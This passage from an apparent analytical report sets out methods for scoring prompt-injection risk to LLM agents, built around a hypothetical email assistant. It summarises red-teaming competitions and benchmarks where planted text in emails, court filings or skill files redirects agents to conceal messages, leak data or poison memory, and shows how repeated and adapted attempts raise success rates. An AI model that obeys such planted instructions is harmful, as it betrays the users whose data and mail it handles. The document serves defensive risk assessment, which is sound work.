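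effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

Risk levels run from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical. Implementation status is 0 for no mitigation, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. A Critical threat with a partial mitigation has an effective risk of 2, the same as a Medium threat with no mitigation. If the company makes the employee approve every outgoing message and counts that as a complete mitigation, the effective risk is zero. In AIVSS, mitigation lowers a score by at most a third.

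The adjustment can count the same defence twice. MAESTRO defines likelihood as the probability of exploitation "given current controls", so an analyst who follows this definition already lowers the likelihood to account for the approval step, and the formula then lowers the risk for it again. But the guide presents the formula as a starting point and calls for a separate judgement of residual risk, because a complete mitigation may rest on assumptions that later fail.

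### A three-factor score and its own test

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, used MAESTRO's layers to analyse an agent that monitors network traffic, but they scored the threats with a formula of their own:

risk = likelihood × impact × exploitability

Each factor is 1, 2 or 3, so the product can take only ten values between 1 and 27. Zambare and colleagues call a score of 9 high priority, and all ten of their threats scored at least 9. Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, scored highest, at 27.

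Exploitability means how easily an attacker can carry out the threat, and likelihood normally includes this already. Multiplying by both gives ease of attack extra weight. It also allows odd combinations, such as a threat that is highly likely but hard to carry out. For the email assistant, if an analyst rates likelihood and impact at 3 each, the score is 9, 18 or 27, depending on the exploitability rating.

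Zambare and colleagues tested two of the ten threats. To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, and the agent's updates slowed from every 7 or 8 seconds to more than 13. To test knowledge-base poisoning, they added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then captured traffic for much longer than needed, which slowed its detection of real attacks.

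The researchers concluded that the poisoning test showed a low-effort, high-impact attack. Yet their table rates its exploitability as low, which gives it a score of 9, tied for the lowest. A high rating would have given it 27, tied for the highest. The low rating may still be defensible, because the researchers edited the file directly and an outsider would first have to gain access to it. But they don't say which judgement should prevail, and they didn't change the score after the test.

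### Cox's objection to risk matrices

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that tables of this kind, usually called risk matrices, can rank threats in the wrong order. In a matrix with two levels on each axis and a cut point at 0.5, a threat with a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.51 is High on both axes. A threat with a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 1.0 is High only on impact, so it ranks lower, even though its expected harm is 0.49 and the first threat's is 0.26.

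Moia and colleagues point out the same reversal in their own ratings. User data exfiltration, with a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of 3.75, has a product of 24.4 and is labelled High. An attack that stops the model from using some of its capabilities scored 5.75 on both, for a product of 33.1, but is labelled Medium. The labels differ because 6.5 is above the cut point of 6 and 5.75 is below it. The products come from ordinal ratings, so they don't prove that the second threat is worse, but they do show that the labels depart from the method's own definition of risk as likelihood times impact.

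The errors get worse when likely threats tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, calls this pattern quite common. Suppose that likelihood and impact add up to 0.75 for every threat on a list. A threat with likelihood 0.10 and impact 0.65 has a product of only 0.065, but the matrix rates it Medium because its impact is High. A threat with likelihood 0.35 and impact 0.40 has a product of 0.14, but the matrix rates it Low because it is Low on both axes. On this list, every threat rated Low has a larger product than every threat rated Medium, so a random ranking would be better than the matrix's.

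The email assistant's threats may well follow this pattern, though nobody has published data that would confirm it. A planted message that slightly distorts a summary is probably common and does little harm, while one used to steal the merger plans is probably rare and does serious harm.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because so many different risks share a cell. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the 2008 paper defined consequences poorly and did not properly describe the likelihood levels. Better definitions would help two analysts choose the same cell, but they would not prevent the reversals, which come from the cut points and occur even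 when everyone rates perfectly.

Defenders also argue, more convincingly, that a matrix structures a discussion and records what people assumed. If a team writes down that it chose "Likely" because the email assistant sends messages without approval, it knows which entry to revisit when the company adds an approval step. A colleague who disagrees can challenge the reason and not just the label. However, these benefits come from the written reasons, which a team can keep without ranking its threats by cell colour.

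*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the levels with ranges of values and probability distributions. For example, an analyst might estimate that the email assistant will receive 50 to 1,000 malicious messages a year and that 0.1% to 5% of them will succeed. That gives a range from one success in twenty years to fifty a year. The range is too wide to settle many decisions, but it shows how uncertain the analyst is, which a rating of "Likely" does not.

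### Attack-defence trees

A matrix treats each threat as a single event, although many attacks need several steps. An attack-defence tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and breaks it into the steps that lead there, with defences attached to the steps they hinder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds such trees for a healthcare assistant that reads patient records and calls outside tools.

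They score how easy each step is with the exploitability formula from CVSS version 3.1:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each term has a fixed weight for each possible answer. An attack that works over a network, needs no special conditions or privileges, and requires nothing from a user gets the maximum:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

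The scores then move up the tree. An OR node, where any one of several steps is enough, takes the highest score below it, because the attacker will choose the easiest route. An AND node, where the attacker needs every step, takes the lowest score, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. A sequence of steps in a fixed order also takes the lowest score.

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's prompt injection example, the attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model. The attacker can do this in five ways, including through a stolen key (2.07), a hijacked user account (2.84) or a compromised user device (3.89). The OR node takes 3.89. The attacker then has to deliver a malicious prompt, either directly or through an outside source. This step also scores 3.89, so the whole path has an exploitability of 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi add impact only once, at the root. Here the impact is 3.60,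 for a serious loss of integrity, and the sum rounds up to a final score of 7.5 (High).

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step by finding a published vulnerability (CVE) in other software that involves the same technique and copying its exploitability ratings. If several CVEs fit, they use the one easiest to exploit. If none fits, as happens with newer attacks on language models, they choose a CVE with a similar attack surface and preconditions, adapt its ratings and record their reasons. They also rate the attack itself as complex unless most of its preconditions are simple.

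This gives the ratings a documented source, which the matrices lack. But a CVE's exploitability describes how hard it was to attack a different product. Nagaraja and Bahsi use it to approximate likelihood, which CVSS does not measure.

An attack tree for the email assistant might have document theft at its root. The attacker first has to get text into the assistant's input through an email, a web page or a calendar entry. Anyone can send an email, so this step scores 3.89. The assistant then has to read the text and act on it, which it does only when the employee asks for a summary. User interaction therefore counts as required, and this step scores 2.84. The path's score is the lower of the two. With an impact of 3.60 for a serious loss of confidentiality, the final score is 6.5 (Medium). If the assistant processed new mail automatically, the final score would be 7.5 (High).

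Adding human approval would not lower the score of 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi model approval as a change in user interaction from "none" to "required", and this assistant is already rated "required". The metric has only those two values, so the rating is the same whether an employee asks for a summary or checks every outgoing message.

Taking the highest or lowest score uses only the order of the ratings, which suits an ordinal scale better than multiplying them, but probabilities don't combine this way. If an attacker has three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27%. If the attack instead needs two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of working, it succeeds 1% of the time. The tree would give both attacks the same score as a single step that works 10% of the time.

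This affects how useful a second defence appears. In the prompt injection example, strengthening all five preconditions lowers the final score from 7.5 to 5.3. Adding protections to the prompt step as well, including human approval of high-impact actions, leaves it at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it helps a team avoid duplicating a reduction it already has, though they accept that approval still makes the system safer in operation. But if each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, the two together would stop 99%, so a team that relied on the score could reject a defence that would have cut its successful attacks by nine-tenths.

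Thirteen of the 15 attack paths across three goals also received the same final score, 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is because they chose attacks that anyone can launch over a network and gave every goal the same level of impact. They warn that equal scores do not mean equal risks, and they consider it more important which branch of the tree a defence would block. For the email assistant, the tree shows that blocking one route, such as web pages, achieves little while strangers can still send it mail. That conclusion depends on the structure of the tree, so it would hold even if the numbers were quite far off.

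### A score that a language model assigns

In all the methods so far, people choose the ratings. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, give this job to a language model. Their Skill Agentic Risk Score applies to add-on skills for agents. The model reads a skill's instructions, code and settings without running anything, and rates five dimensions from 0 to 3:

- instruction fidelity risk (IFR), or how easily outside text can redirect the skill
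- data gravity (DG), or how sensitive the data is
- action irreversibility (AI), or how hard the skill's actions are to undo
- blast radius (BR), or how far the harm can spread
- chain amplification (CA), or how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

The score is a weighted sum, scaled to run from 0 to 10:

score = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

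Hossain and colleagues score a hypothetical skill that searches a mailbox and deletes matching messages. They rate it 3 for instruction fidelity risk, because the user's words go directly into the command, and 3 for irreversibility. It gets 2 for data gravity, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chain amplification. The total is 19.5, which gives a score of 7.2 (High). The email assistant could receive the same ratings except for blast radius, which would be 3 because the assistant can send mail to other organisations. Its score would be 8.7, also High. Having employees approve outgoing messages would not clearly change any of the five ratings, since an approved message is just as hard to take back once sent.

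Instruction fidelity risk is the only dimension that bears much on whether an attack would work, and the formula adds it to the others. A skill that no outside text could redirect would be rated 0 on this dimension, but it would still score 7.8 if its other four ratings were 3. If the formula multiplied the chance of success by the harm, the skill's risk from prompt injection would be zero. The high score could still be a fair warning if the skill's own author is malicious, which is the main danger Hossain and colleagues set out to detect.

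Hossain and colleagues describe the weights as a design choice, and the weights seem to matter little. For the average skill that poisons an agent's memory, equal weights would change the score only from 6.65 to 6.59. The choice of judging model matters far more. On a labelled set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, detection rates across four models ranged from 35% to 95%, and the average score ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. The researchers recommend combining several judging models. They also warn that the author of a malicious skill could plant text aimed at the judging model, so the scoring method is open to prompt injection.

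The judge also fills in a CVSS version 4.0 rating for each skill. It set exploit maturity to "attacked" for a skill that controls Windows desktops, and the paper describes this as confirmed active exploitation. But the judge receives only the skill's files, which are not evidence that anyone has attacked the skill.

### A model of the whole deployment

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that analysts should score a deployment as a whole, including the tools and authority it gives the model. They write risk as a function of five inputs:

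R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E is exposure, which is how many users, documents, tools and channels can reach the system. F is feasibility, which covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs and whether the attack can be repeated. I is impact, and D is the maturity of the defences. O is observability, which is whether the organisation could later reconstruct what happened.

The email assistant has high exposure because any stranger can write to it. Its observability depends on whether the logs would show which incoming message caused it to forward a contract. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give agents that handle email, calendars and browsing a typical priority of "high", because untrusted messages can trigger actions under the user's authority. They give the same rating to five of their seven example deployments.

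Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against ranking threats by attack success rate alone. A jailbreak that usually works on an isolated chatbot may matter less than an injection that rarely works on an agent with access to private documents. But they give no scales, weights or formula for combining their model's five inputs. The model works better as a checklist than as a score, because two teams could agree on all five inputs and still rank their threats differently.

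### Where the likelihood figures come from

None of these methods requires a count of attempts or a measured success rate. Any likelihood figures they use are judgements or values taken from other software.

| Method | What it takes as input | Where its likelihood figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating | Twelve factors, each from 0 to 9 | An analyst's ratings of the attackers and the weakness |
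| MAESTRO | Severity level, likelihood level and state of the defences | An analyst's choice among four descriptions |
| Three-factor score of Zambare and colleagues | Likelihood, impact and exploitability, each from 1 to 3 | An analyst's rating, with ease of attack as an extra multiplier |
| Attack-defence tree of Nagaraja and Bahsi | Attack steps, CVSS version 3.1 ratings for each step and the impact of the goal | Exploitability of similar CVEs, or of analogous ones if none matches |
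| Skill Agentic Risk Score of Hossain and colleagues | A skill's files, which a language model rates on five dimensions | No separate figure; the nearest is the model's rating of how easily text can redirect the skill |
| Five-input model of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Exposure, feasibility, impact, defence maturity and observability | An analyst's view of exposure and feasibility, with no set scale |
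| AIVSS | A CVSS version 4.0 score, ten agent factors, exploit maturity and mitigation | No separate figure; exploit maturity changes the size of the uplift |

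## Attack tests and what they say about likelihood

In an attack test, testers attack an agent many times in a simulated setting and record the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate measures the probability that an attempt works, which most scoring methods leave to an analyst's judgement. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers use and on what they count as an attempt and a success.

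### How a test produces a success rate

CAISI based its hijacking tests on AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. In each trial, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and comes across planted text with instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

Newer tests follow the same pattern with more scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, which closely resembles the email assistant, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the inbox contains a fake marketing email whose text the participant can write. The participant wins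 if the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two automatic judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included whether the reply concealed the attack, and every score had to be above 7. The concealment rule lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the other criteria in about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. A company worried about stolen documents would care more about the 16% figure, because the documents are gone even if the employee notices the attack.

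Other tests define a successful attack differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest, also on AgentDojo, in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the malicious task and the user's own task. The paper's automated attacks had to achieve only the malicious task, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the contest's.

The choice of denominator can change the result as much as the success criterion can. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is better for estimating likelihood because real attackers also make attempts that fail.

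### What the large tests found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 5.7% when participants attacked by talking to the agent directly and 27.1% when they planted text in data it would read. The overall average was 12.7%, although only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper calculates its rates per user session, and one session could apparently include several attempts.

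The 2026 competition counted attempts, usually required concealment, and used different models and scenarios from the 2025 one, so the fall from 27.1% to 3.2% doesn't show that agents became eight times safer.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, instead replayed a fixed set of strong attacks. They designed ten simulated agents, each with three levels of defence. The first level had basic instructions. The second had stricter instructions and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. The third added a check in which the same model judged the exchange. One agent is a legal assistant that can send email. The attacker plants text in a public court filing to make the assistant email protected witness information to an outside address.

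The researchers collected 194,331 unique attacks through an online game with 947 players. From the 10,935 that succeeded, they chose the 210 that worked best across seven models. They then ran each agent's 21 attacks five times at each defence level, for 3,150 runs per model, and tested 34 models. Each run received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matched what the attacker wanted, and a model's vulnerability score is the average:

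vulnerability = average over 30 agent and defence combinations of (average over 21 attacks of (average over 5 runs))

Among the models tested with reasoning switched on, Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.59. Runs can earn partial credit, so these scores are not strictly success rates. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks worked completely or that every attack earned half credit.

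| Test | What the testers attacked | Unit behind the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, hijacking tests | One model, five malicious tasks | One attempt at each task | 57% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models, 44 scenarios | User session | 27.1% for planted text |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 41 scenarios | Attempt, usually with concealment required | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
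| Bazinska and colleagues | 34 models, 10 agents, 3 defence levels | Run of a selected attack, with partial credit | 0.20 for Grok 4, 0.59 for Qwen3 32B |

Bazinska and colleagues also give each score a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. They resample the results of the five runs at random many times, recalculate the score each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. Because the attacks stay fixed, the interval shows how much the score would vary if someone repeated the same attacks. It doesn't measure how the model would do against other attacks, which is much more uncertain. The 210 selected attacks had a mean score of 0.56, while the attacks left after the researchers removed the best ones averaged 0.18.

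The intervals from the 2026 competition are even narrower. For agents that use tools, the success rate is 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. But a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and many attempts were variations on one another. A competition with other participants could easily produce a rate well outside that interval.

### Repeated attempts

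An attacker who fails can usually try again, and sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Even at 0.5%, the lowest rate in the 2026 competition, the chance is 39% in 100 attempts.

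Some published tests report attack success rates both for a single attempt and after many attempts, so we can check the formula against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without added safeguards.

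| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has no chance in half the scenarios and a 2% chance per attempt in the other half. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts 63% after 100 attempts. But the attacker succeeds in 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, which is 43% overall. Applying the formula to the average rate overstates the result whenever success rates differ between scenarios but attempts within each scenario are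 independent. In CAISI's tests, the rates differed widely between the five malicious tasks.

The formula's estimate can also be too high when a company responds to failed attempts. If a failed attempt triggers an alert and the company blocks the sender, the next attempt is less likely to get through.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's success rate is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 5% for the next 50, because the attacker learned from the failures. The probability of at least one success is then 95%, compared with 63% at a constant 1%. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models began to come faster after thousands of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective approaches and were reusing them.

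Reuse matters even more once an attack has worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The average attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, so a proven attack was about a hundred times more likely to work than an average one. If 200 unrelated attackers each send the email assistant one malicious message with a 0.5% chance of success, the company should expect one success. It should expect about 100 if a single attacker sends a proven message 200 times, unless someone notices and intervenes.

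Success rates over several attempts are also hard to convert into a rate per attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a general Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The rate per attempt is about 0.13% if every scenario is equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent, but 2% if attacks always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. For 200 malicious emails a year, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.3 in the first case and 4 in the second.

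The same model had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios that attackers would create, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Test designers don't sample scenarios at random from future attacks, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Attackers who adapt to the target

A fixed test set contains known attacks, often found against older or weaker models, and developers can train new models to resist them. After the 2026 competition, for instance, Gray Swan shared attack data with the laboratories whose models were included. Real attackers can respond by writing new attacks and adjusting them until they work.

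In CAISI's tests, the attack success rate against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% to 81%, which shows how large the difference can be. The testers developed their attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on held-back tasks, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on one deployment and succeed against another without knowing its details.

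The result also depends on which models the attacks were found on, and a test set built mostly from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL in the 2026 competition worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern and argues that tests must keep changing as attackers do.

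Adaptive tests can also overstate the danger. Participants in the 2026 competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action the agent had to take. An outsider attacking the email assistant would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

However, the rates are not a strict upper bound, because they average over beginners and experts, and the concealment rule excludes attacks that did harm openly. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%. An attacker with a collection like that would do far better than the average participant, even with less information about the target.

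### Whether rankings of models hold

A company choosing a model for its email assistant may care more about which model is safest than about the exact rate. The competition's ranking only partly held in the rerun of the 2,679 attacks. The Claude models were the most resistant both times, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst in the competition, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse in the rerun.

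Bazinska and colleagues tested their ranking by changing one part of the benchmark at a time. Using three times as many attacks, or leaving out each attack's results on the model it was written for, changed the ranking little or not at all. They then had a language model adapt the attacks to ten new agents. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. When they adapted those attacks back to the original agents, which weakened them further, the correlation fell to 0.57. They concluded that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of agents.

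Bazinska and colleagues report that random rankings would fall below these two correlations about 97% and 90% of the time, respectively. Those percentages match what chance would produce with seven models, the number used to collect the attacks. With all 34 models, a random ranking would almost never reach 0.57. The check therefore seems to cover far fewer models than the published ranking. The second correlation is also weak support, because a random ranking would do as well about 10% of the time.

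A difference between models on one benchmark can disappear on another. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on several benchmarks, with and without defences. On AgentDojo without a defence, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 6.8% against the newer GPT-5.2. On Agent Security Bench, attacks using planted text succeeded 62.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 63.2% against GPT-5.2. A company that looked only at AgentDojo would conclude that the upgrade had removed most of the problem.

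A low attack success rate is reassuring only if the agent can do its ordinary work. Qwen2-72B, an older model, had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, but it completed only about 9% of its users' tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attackers' tasks either. On Agent Security Bench, planted text succeeded against it 23.8% of the time.

How an agent connects to the world can change the result of an attack test as much as which model it uses. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. A single safety ranking for the model would hide this difference. An email assistant that reads messages through a mail program's interface may also perform differently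 from one that works through the screen.

General rules for choosing a model are no more stable. Bazinska and colleagues found that most models were safer when they reasoned before answering. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Neither study found that larger models were reliably safer.

New model versions usually resist old attacks better. In the rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. However, if these tests replay attacks found on earlier models, they may understate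 how well new attacks would work.

The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, about ten weeks after the September system card. A company can reasonably use published tests to rule out models that do badly on several of them. To choose between the remaining models, it needs to test its own assistant, with its own tools and permissions, and repeat the test after each update.

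### Automatic scoring of single actions

Some defences use a risk scorer, which estimates how dangerous each proposed action is before the agent takes it and can block the action. If such a scorer were accurate, it would also help measure likelihood, because its log would record how often agents attempt harmful actions.

Pan and colleagues propose a defence that scores each action in two ways. Rules assign the first score based on the tool's name, personal data in the request, and whether anything goes to an outside address. A language model then assigns a second score based on the context. The method samples 200 possible outcomes of the action and calculates a weighted average of the worst 5%, to catch rare but severe results. It compares that figure with a risk budget for the whole task, which earlier actions have partly used up. If the action would exceed the budget, the agent must try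 something else, and after several failures the task ends.

The rules count both "send" and "email" as danger words, and they assign the highest risk level to any tool with at least two danger words in its name. If the email assistant had a tool called "send_email", that tool would start at "critical" even for a routine note to a colleague, before the language model's score is taken into account.

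Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.68% and a false negative rate of 3.93% for this defence, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. By their definitions, it wrongly flagged more than a third of harmless cases as risky and missed about 4% of risky ones.

The figures don't support that reading. The same paper reports that the defended agent completed 63.32% of its tasks and that 3.93% of attacks succeeded. The "false positive rate" is exactly the share of tasks the agent did not complete, and the "false negative rate" is exactly the attack success rate. The same is true of all six comparison rows, including the agent with no defence, which has a false positive rate of 43.26% without any scorer to raise an alarm. An agent can fail a task for many reasons other than a false alarm, and an attack can fail without any scorer detecting it.

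The numbers are still useful as whole-task results. The defence cut the attack success rate from 47.51% to 3.93% and raised the task completion rate from 56.74% to 63.32%. AgentSentinel, a rival method, cut the attack success rate to 4.96%, but the agent completed only about 10% of its tasks. These results come from existing benchmarks, so attackers who knew how the scorer worked might do better.

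A separate comparison in the paper comes closer to measuring the scorer's judgement, by testing whether the defence correctly allows or denies an agent's next action. Averaged over two models, the defence was right 97% of the time for an agent that handles health records, but only 58% of the time for one that browses the web. Guessing would be right half the time if both answers were equally common. Accuracy measured on one type of agent therefore can't be assumed for another.

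Even a good scorer's alarms are hard to interpret unless we know how common attacks are. Suppose the email assistant takes 20,000 actions a year, 200 of which result from injected instructions. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and misses 4% of harmful ones would raise 198 false alarms and 192 correct ones. If only 20 actions were harmful, it would raise about 200 false alarms and 19 correct ones. The scorer's error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from about half to less than a tenth.

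### From a test result to a likelihood

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works once malicious text has reached a particular model in a particular set-up. Before that, a spam filter may remove the message, or the employee may never ask for a summary that includes it. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show what a poisoned document does to a model but not how likely the agent is to retrieve that document. If strangers send the email assistant 200 malicious messages and the filter stops 160, the success rate applies to the remaining 40. Multiplying it by 200 would overstate the number of successes fivefold.

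The number of attempts has to come from outside the test, and better testing does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about it.

Attack tests also don't measure how much a successful attack would cost. In CAISI's tests, the task that involved stealing and deleting files had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against ignoring the task because of that. If theft succeeds 5% of the time and costs $50,000, each attempt has an expected cost of $2,500. An email to a stranger that succeeds 90% of the time and costs $10 has an expected cost of $9. A ranking by success rate would put the email above the theft.

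Tests are more informative when a company compares two versions of the same assistant. If requiring approval for outgoing mail cuts the success rate of attackers who have had time to adapt from 4% to 1%, the expected number of successful attacks falls by three-quarters, whether the company receives 20 malicious messages a year or 2,000. This assumes that attackers attempt as many attacks as before and do not switch to an untested route, such as a calendar invitation.

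## Records of attacks on deployed agents

The missing number of attempts has to come from records of real attacks. Defenders of ordinary software have collected such records for years and use them to check their predictions. The records for agents are much more limited, and most of the confirmed attacks exploited conventional weaknesses in the software around the model.

### How defenders check predictions for ordinary software

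The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, maintains the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry:

- the vulnerability has a CVE identifier
- there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to
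- affected organisations have a clear action to take, such as installing the vendor's update

CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including running exploit code against a system that turns out not to be vulnerable or against a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to attract attacks). It doesn't count scanning, security research or published demonstrations. An entry therefore shows that someone has tried to exploit the flaw at least once, but not how many attempts there were or how many worked.

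The catalogue held 1,228 entries in December 2024, or 0.5% of about 260,000 CVEs, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST paper. Mell and Spring cite another study in which 5% of vulnerabilities had observed exploitation. They expect some gap because CISA includes only flaws relevant to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked it.

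For each CVE, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation in the next 30 days. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, the developers collect information about vulnerabilities and, separately, daily evidence of exploitation. They train a model to find the relationship between the two, measure its performance and adjust it, then use it to produce new estimates every day. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the first version used only 16 variables, ran in a spreadsheet and predicted exploitation in the first year after a flaw's publication. Later versions use several thousand inputs. Mell and Spring report that the evidence of exploitation comes from a few security companies with sensors on their customers' systems.

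The developers can use this evidence to calibrate EPSS because it covers CVEs with no observed attacks as well as those with some. If EPSS gives 1,000 CVEs a score of 10% on the same day, the sensors should detect exploitation of about 100 of them within 30 days.

In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version of EPSS, which covers more than 318,000 CVEs. The company, which builds the model, tested how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. On the measure used, random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 5 scored 0.633, and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. These scores depend only on the order of the flaws, so halving every probability would not change them, and they don't measure calibration. Empirical Security reports that it also improved the calibration but gives no figure.

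An EPSS score estimates the likelihood that sensors will detect exploitation of a flaw anywhere, not the likelihood that a particular company will suffer an attack. A flaw can have a score of 90% while most of the companies that run the software see no attack on it that month.

Mell and Spring's paper deals with another weakness. EPSS deliberately ignores past exploitation, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. The paper proposes a measure called LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities", which uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. If p₁ to pₙ are the scores for successive 30-day periods, a simplified version is:

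LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A flaw that scored 5% in each of 12 periods has an LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, although no single score looked urgent. Adding up the LEV values of all CVEs gives a minimum estimate of how many have been exploited. Maintainers of a list like KEV can compare that total with their number of entries to see how many exploited CVEs they may be missing.

Mell and Spring do not know LEV's margin of error, because the exploitation data they would need to test it is not public. Even for ordinary software, outsiders have to rely on the few companies that hold the data.

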